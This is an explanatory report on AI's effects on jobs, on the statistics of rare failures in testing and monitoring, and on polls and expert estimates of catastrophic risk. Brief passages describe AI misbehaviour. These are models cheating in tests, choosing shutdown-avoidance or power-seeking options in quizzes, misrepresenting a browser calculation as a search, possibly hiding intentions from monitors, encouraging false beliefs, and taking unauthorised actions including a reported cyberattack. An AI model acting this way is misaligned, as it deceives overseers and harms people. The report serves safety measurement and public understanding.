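In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, while 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

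### How likely workers think they are to lose their own jobs

Pew asked about the whole country over two decades, so someone could expect fewer jobs and still feel secure in their own. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their own job to AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Many workers saw much less risk than these averages suggest, since 40% of users and 53% of non-users put the chance below 5%.

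Workers' average estimate of a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years is very high. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% within a year, or about 24% over two years. AI alone would therefore account for most of the job losses workers expect. People may also give a higher number when a question names a frightening cause. If the 20% estimate is right, about one in five workers will have lost a job to AI by spring 2028, which researchers will be able to check.

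People who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs to it, whereas in Anthropic's survey the people who used AI daily at work worried less about becoming dependent on it. Among workers in similar occupations, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk of job loss. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people become afraid when they watch AI do the central part of their job. But some people may use AI more because they already fear being replaced.

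### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public's expectations of AI with those of people who build it. Anthropic, which published the study, surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026. It asked only respondents with jobs about their own work.

| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
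|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (public: those who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. A nurse and an Anthropic engineer who each expect AI to do half their work would therefore tend to forecast similar unemployment. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, much less about what it would then do to jobs. If so, the public's fear will probably grow as more people share the staff's view of AI. When Anthropic's pollster repeated the survey in September, the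 share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people believe its products will soon be able to do most office work. Its staff know the technology well but share that interest. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says the public sample came from an opt-in online panel. The public could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out, so the share of all adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery could be as low as 31%. Agreement between the groups also does not show that they are right about unemployment, since few people in either are likely to be labour economists.

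### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. It then compares workers of the same age in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers, with those in the other three.

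Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier.

The table applies the study's percentages to a starting group of 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. This does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work.

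| Jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| All occupations | 100 | 98 |

Growth in the less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of the loss. A graduate who becomes an electrician because they can't find programming work also widens the 19% gap twice, since the more exposed group shrinks and the less exposed group grows. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so young workers did fall behind older ones.

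Experienced workers in the exposed occupations suffered no comparable decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from years of practice. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Employers hired fewer young workers in exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

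The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to require more education, and adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. Education may explain part of the gap independently of AI, because the pandemic disrupted schooling, or AI may be replacing what graduates learned at college. The decline also began before ChatGPT was released. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and have since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

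From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP records, but only 2 points behind in a large national survey by the Census Bureau, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two sources had similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. ADP's records also overrepresent large firms, so some young people may have found work at smaller firms outside the sample.

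### Why other studies find little change

Even in the ADP records, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Most studies of the whole workforce have found no clear effect of AI. Hartley and colleagues compared more and less exposed occupations using online job adverts and a government household survey. In the more exposed occupations, adverts fell slightly and moves into unemployment rose slightly, but both changes were small enough to be chance. The results were precise enough to rule out anything close to mass job losses.

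Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings, a think tank, looked at whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast and found it broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Yale analysis still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

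Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company's economist Peter McCrory, a co-author of the expectations study, sees no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. An earlier Anthropic study also found no faster rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but it did find suggestive evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

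These findings are compatible with the ADP results. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. A study of layoffs would miss graduates who are never hired, because they have not lost a job. Job adverts should reveal a fall in hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that AI also makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

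Both teams cite the same study of unemployment claims in California. Hartley and colleagues say it agrees with their finding on layoffs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention its suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

There are signs of slower job growth outside the United States too. In August 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that industries more exposed to AI had added jobs more slowly since late 2022, according to the Korean news report *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026). The pattern was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and in call centres and entry-level jobs.

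Layoff announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Since 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several other large companies have cited AI as a reason for cutting jobs. But a company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses, because chatbots were built to answer customers' questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

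The number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow at about the same pace as other white-collar work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing.

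That comparison makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation, but it does not prove that chatbots are responsible. Self-service websites and apps could also have reduced the number of calls. Still, companies expect AI to save them money. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, appears to be an exception. Sellers reported in August 2026 that its outsourcing sector was still growing. Call centre employment there nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

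Call-centre employment can fall worldwide while growing in the Philippines if companies close centres in rich countries and send the remaining work abroad. Rogelberg (2026) describes this kind of hiring in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Outsource Accelerator reported that large American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home. However, the period in which Philippine employment nearly doubled was mostly before ChatGPT's release, so that figure does not show how fast the industry has grown since.

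Some economists think AI is helping the customer support industry to expand. They cite the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century principle that making something cheaper to use can increase its total use. If AI lets each worker handle more customers, support becomes cheaper, and companies may offer it to customers who previously got none.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 (3.7%), according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. The consulting firm WDGC thinks the fall may be closer to 10%. Between 30% and 45% of American call centre workers leave every year, so employers could make either cut without dismissing anyone, by leaving some vacancies unfilled. The loss would then fall on applicants, who cannot know that a job would have existed without AI.

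Workers who leave call centres in the middle-income countries that Revelio studied often end up worse off. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Revelio does not compare these workers with people who left before chatbots arrived, so it is unclear how much of this is new.

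### Why better AI can mean more job losses

Unlike the harm from a wrong medical answer or a stalled robotaxi, job losses come from AI systems that work. Multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate therefore cannot predict how many people will lose their jobs. Suppose a company with 1,000 call centre workers installs a chatbot that settles 60% of customers' questions and passes the rest to a person. If the number of questions stays the same, the company needs 400 workers. If a better chatbot settles 80%, the failure rate halves and the company needs only 200 workers.

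Demand can make up for this, as the Jevons paradox suggests, but the better the chatbot, the more demand has to grow. To keep all 1,000 workers busy, the company would need two and a half times as many questions with the first chatbot and five times as many with the second. Growth in the Philippines shows that employment can rise while costs fall with current AI, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot that rarely needs help.

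How much workers should fear AI depends on how many companies use it as well as how good it is. Suppose a city has ten call centres with 100 workers each, and 30 people leave each centre every year. If one centre adopts a chatbot and halves its workforce, it can leave those 30 places empty and dismiss another 20 people, who can apply for 270 vacancies at the other nine. If all ten centres do the same, they dismiss 200 people and there are no vacancies. Each dismissed worker's prospects are much worse, although the chatbot is the same. Wider adoption can therefore justify more personal fear, as it does with Grok's sexualised images but not with independent failures.

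AI use at work could still grow a lot. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of American workers using AI in their jobs levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s during 2025, and that it was below 25% in Italy, Canada and Japan. Anthropic's earlier study found that people use AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could already do. Low unemployment today is therefore limited reassurance about what will happen when more companies use AI for more of their work.

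The gains and losses also go to different people, as they do with hiring software. Employers save on wages, customers may pay less or wait less, and experienced workers can get more done, while the people who would have had the jobs lose out. The market does not require those who gain to compensate them.

### What might happen next

Slower hiring of young people and the decline of call centres are partly visible harms, while mass unemployment caused by AI is still speculative. A person finishing a degree in a field exposed to AI has more reason to worry now than a 45-year-old already working in it.

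Official American projections suggest a gradual change. Anthropic's earlier study found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects occupations where people already use AI heavily to grow more slowly through 2034. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model of the economy in 2030, includes more dramatic possibilities. In the model, if AI raises economic growth to as much as about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects, although society as a whole is much wealthier.

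The expectations study fed people's answers into the economic model behind that tool. The typical member of the public's answers implied American growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the typical Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. Growth in recent decades has usually been between 2% and 3%, so the staff's expectations lie far outside the range in which the model predicts little harm to workers. These results depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet and come from a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

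Fear can also do damage before any jobs disappear. Hartley and colleagues cite research showing that workers change their spending when they think they might be laid off. If millions of people cut back because they expect AI to replace them, some shops and restaurants will lose business even if the prediction is wrong.

Economists who doubt the forecasts of mass unemployment point out that computers and the internet did not cause it, and that employment and wages eventually grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the recovery after earlier waves of technology to people's general abilities, which let them move to tasks machines could not do when machines took over particular tasks. This is a good reason for optimism as long as such tasks remain plentiful and people can learn them quickly enough. It is a much weaker reason if AI becomes about as versatile as the workers it replaces, as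 many of Anthropic's staff appear to expect for their own jobs by 2030.

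## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A company can measure how many customers' questions a chatbot settles before replacing any workers, but its tests would probably never reveal a failure that happens once in ten million uses. If people used the system a billion times a day, that failure would happen about 100 times a day, even though the system had become no less reliable since testing.

### What a clean test shows

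If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. This follows from the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The same rule applies to a robotaxi fleet that has had no fatal crashes.

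| Tests with no failures | Highest rate compatible with them | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their new keyhole operations had no complications. In the published reports they checked, no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. But the reports covered so few patients that the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 based on one report and 12 in 100 based on another.

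AI companies still publish test results that show no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which states that the model made no attempt to get around an automated review. The paper also cites a test by Schoen and colleagues (2025) that found no cases of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate of that cheating could be as high as one in 930.

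A failure that happens once in a million uses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. In a million uses, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%:

**1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 3 million uses. Language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion queries a day, such a failure would happen about 1,000 times daily.

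The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Companies often choose difficult questions on purpose, so a clean result may mean that failures in ordinary use are much rarer than 3/*n*. But a test can also miss the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple school maths problems and found that errors clustered on particular values. In one problem, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's errors came in versions that included the fraction 2/7. A test without that fraction would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

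### Forecasting the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 safe answers and one dangerous one. They call a query's probability of producing the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. It shows how close the model comes to failing even if every answer in the test was safe, and the researchers could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

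Angell and colleagues found that many requests that a model appears to handle safely still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% drew at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk. Suppose people send a chatbot 10,000 queries. One has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

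| Measure | Meaning | In this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability of any query | 20% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold (here 10%) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one bad answer if the chatbot answers every query once | About 28% |

The aggregate risk, meaning the probability of at least one bad answer across *n* queries, is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the probability that one query produces a bad answer. It can be high even if no query is very risky. With a million queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, at least one bad answer is almost certain.

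All three measures depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and 100,000 queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. They assumed that their largest values would follow the Gumbel pattern, in which extreme values become rarer at a steady rate. For example, if a tenth as many queries score above 3 as above 2, a tenth as many score above 4 as above 3. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using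 the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, written ψ (the Greek letter psi), using natural logarithms:

**ψ = −log(−log *p*)**

A higher probability gives a higher score. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel pattern means that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

**log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b***

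The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of *n* queries should score about as high as the top 1/*n* of all queries, so they replace *S*(ψ) with 1/*n* and solve for the score, *Q*(*n*):

**Q(n) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a***

They then reverse the first formula to turn this score back into a probability. In the invented example below, *a* is about −7.7 and *b* about −16.1, so the highest score rises by 0.3 whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

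| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 (in the test) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.9 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.6 | 16% |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic built them from. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely each query was to draw out harmful information.

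When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a company false reassurance.

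A factor of ten is a wide margin. With a forecast of one in 1,000, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The average error across all settings was larger still, at a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. These large errors matter less than their size suggests, because some of the true probabilities were far below one in a billion and would have been negligible either way.

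In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option on any question were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Quiz answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

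The models in these experiments date from 2024, and 90,000 queries is a tiny deployment. The researchers simulated aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, but only by reusing queries they already had. Predicting a billion uses from a test of 10,000 queries means extrapolating 100,000-fold, compared with a hundredfold from 900 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they could not check because doing so would require an enormous number of queries. In most of the misuse experiments, they also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same information.

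The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Even a random sample of real queries may be too small to include every dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a type of prompt that appears once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, while a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times. The line fitted to the test results would describe only the common prompts and might badly underestimate the worst case.

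They tried the method on real messages that had been sent to a chatbot and marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is milder than the behaviours Jones and colleagues studied, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on the 34% figure outside the original experiments.

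Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training a model until its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. They have not tried either version on a model as large as the leading ones.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the new wordings to trick the model being tested. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to about one in 700. A company that tested only the original wording would think the model almost never gives a harmful answer to that request.

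### Making rare failures common enough to measure

In 2026, several research teams have instead tried making a failure more common on purpose and then correcting for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then collected answers from it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It produced estimates that matched those from ordinary repeated testing but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

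Reichherzer and colleagues made failures more common by reversing the effect of safety training. They estimated how often versions of a small model would make specified mistakes, such as writing insecure code. 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct testing. They could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 by checking around 1,000 answers, whereas direct testing can take hundreds of thousands.

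Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They checked their estimates on two small, old models, using events whose true probability they could establish separately, such as whether certain words appeared. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from the smaller model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. A company could use an estimate that rough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one.

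In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) went further, using 8 million generated texts to study outputs that they estimated would occur once in a hundred trillion. They studied a tiny model that writes children's stories, and one of the rare events was a very hard-to-read story. Such extreme estimates are difficult to verify. When Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on events with known probabilities, it produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

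*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model instead of creating an unsafe version. It generates many answers and repeatedly shifts computing power to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure.

These methods could make safety reports much more informative, because a company could publish an estimated failure rate instead of reporting zero observed failures. But researchers have to specify a failure before they can estimate its rate, so the methods help little against dangers nobody has thought of. Some also require access to a model's inner workings, which outsiders do not have for most leading models.

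### Monitoring and quick fixes after release

A company that misses a rare failure in testing may still be able to stop it soon after release, because wide use makes the failure easier to find. If a chatbot with a billion uses a day fails once in every ten million uses, and one failure in a hundred hurts somebody, it causes 100 failures and one injury a day. Five people are hurt if the company fixes the fault within five days, compared with 365 if the fault lasts a year. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT within days. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment, which could warn a company before the first failure.

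OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of how well the company can predict a new model's failures. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Grading software counts 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new answers. After release, OpenAI counts the same behaviours in real conversations and compares the two results. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

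The method also predicted changes better than tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed substantially after release. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

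The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Monitoring revealed the forecasting error, and the behaviour was not very dangerous, so this case supports the argument for releasing a system and watching it closely.

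Monitoring works less well as failures get rarer or harder to recognise. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a system that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times daily. The company also relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which would become less useful if future models wrote less of it or hid their intentions. Users may not report a problem either. Some gave a thumbs-up to conversations in which Claude had encouraged a false belief. A model's maker also cannot correct copies that people have downloaded.

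A quick fix comes too late when a single failure is already a disaster. Yang and colleagues give examples involving AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One unlucky run could delete a company's main database or make an irreversible payment. A model that helped someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands could do even more damage before the model's developer knew anything was wrong. If such a failure had a one-in-a-billion chance per use, a system used a billion times a day would have a 63% chance of causing it on the first day.

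Testing alone cannot rule out failures this rare. To keep the chance of a disaster in a billion uses below 5%, a company would need a failure rate below about one in 20 billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 billion tests without a failure, or 60 tests for every use. Companies therefore have to limit what a system can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve any irreversible action. Yang and colleagues hope that better estimates of rare failures will show where human oversight is most needed.

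Releasing a chatbot and correcting its mistakes later is reasonable if the worst outcome is a rude reply or a wrong date. The case for caution is much stronger when one failure could kill many people, including people who have never used the system. Each use then adds a little to everyone's risk, as each new user did with Grok's sexualised images. But the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and a test with no failures is also compatible with a rate of zero. Such a test may leave us unable to rule out a disaster, but we need other evidence that the system could cause one before we expect it.

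## Human extinction and other catastrophes

The gravest fear about AI is that it will kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless. This harm is speculative, and nobody can measure its rate by testing a chatbot. It was mostly a subject for specialists until September 2026, when it became front-page news.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.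 He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. The companies' researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

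Other events had already made people nervous. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models in internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow down automated AI development. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, offers a less flattering reason for the reaction to Coxon: "fear sells".

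### What the polls asked

Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the results, published on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern. The 73% in the headline combines the first two groups, so it includes anyone who was at least somewhat concerned, however unlikely they thought the danger was. When respondents had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

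A poll for Politico two weeks earlier used stronger wording, asking 2,064 adults about the risk of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The polling company Public First conducted the survey online, and if it used an opt-in panel of the kind Roser warns about, the 17% could be much too high.

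In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development, while only 30% in Quinnipiac's wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, and 47% did. The different answer options probably explain more of the gap than any change in opinion between the middle and the end of September.

Concern also varies with political identity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. AI advanced over the same period for both groups, so those advances alone cannot explain the rise among liberals.

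The public appears less alarmed when asked for a probability. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the public's answer was 35%, below the median AI expert's 62% and the 70% given by the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Extinction caused by AI would also count as such an event, so a person who answers 35% cannot consistently think it is more than 35% likely by 2050.

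### What the experts estimated

The most quoted expert estimate comes from a 2023 survey, one of four that the research group AI Impacts has conducted since 2016, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. In it, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the lowest and highest 5% of answers, the range was 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

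Another question in that survey asked researchers to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of them then gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has put related questions to other groups. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Its 2026 panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

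| Who answered, and when | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts on the panel, 2026, assuming slow progress | Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% |
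| AI experts on the panel, 2026, assuming rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 10% |

The panel's estimates for the near future were much lower. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study's much higher figures for 2030 covered a far wider range of disasters, including purely financial ones.

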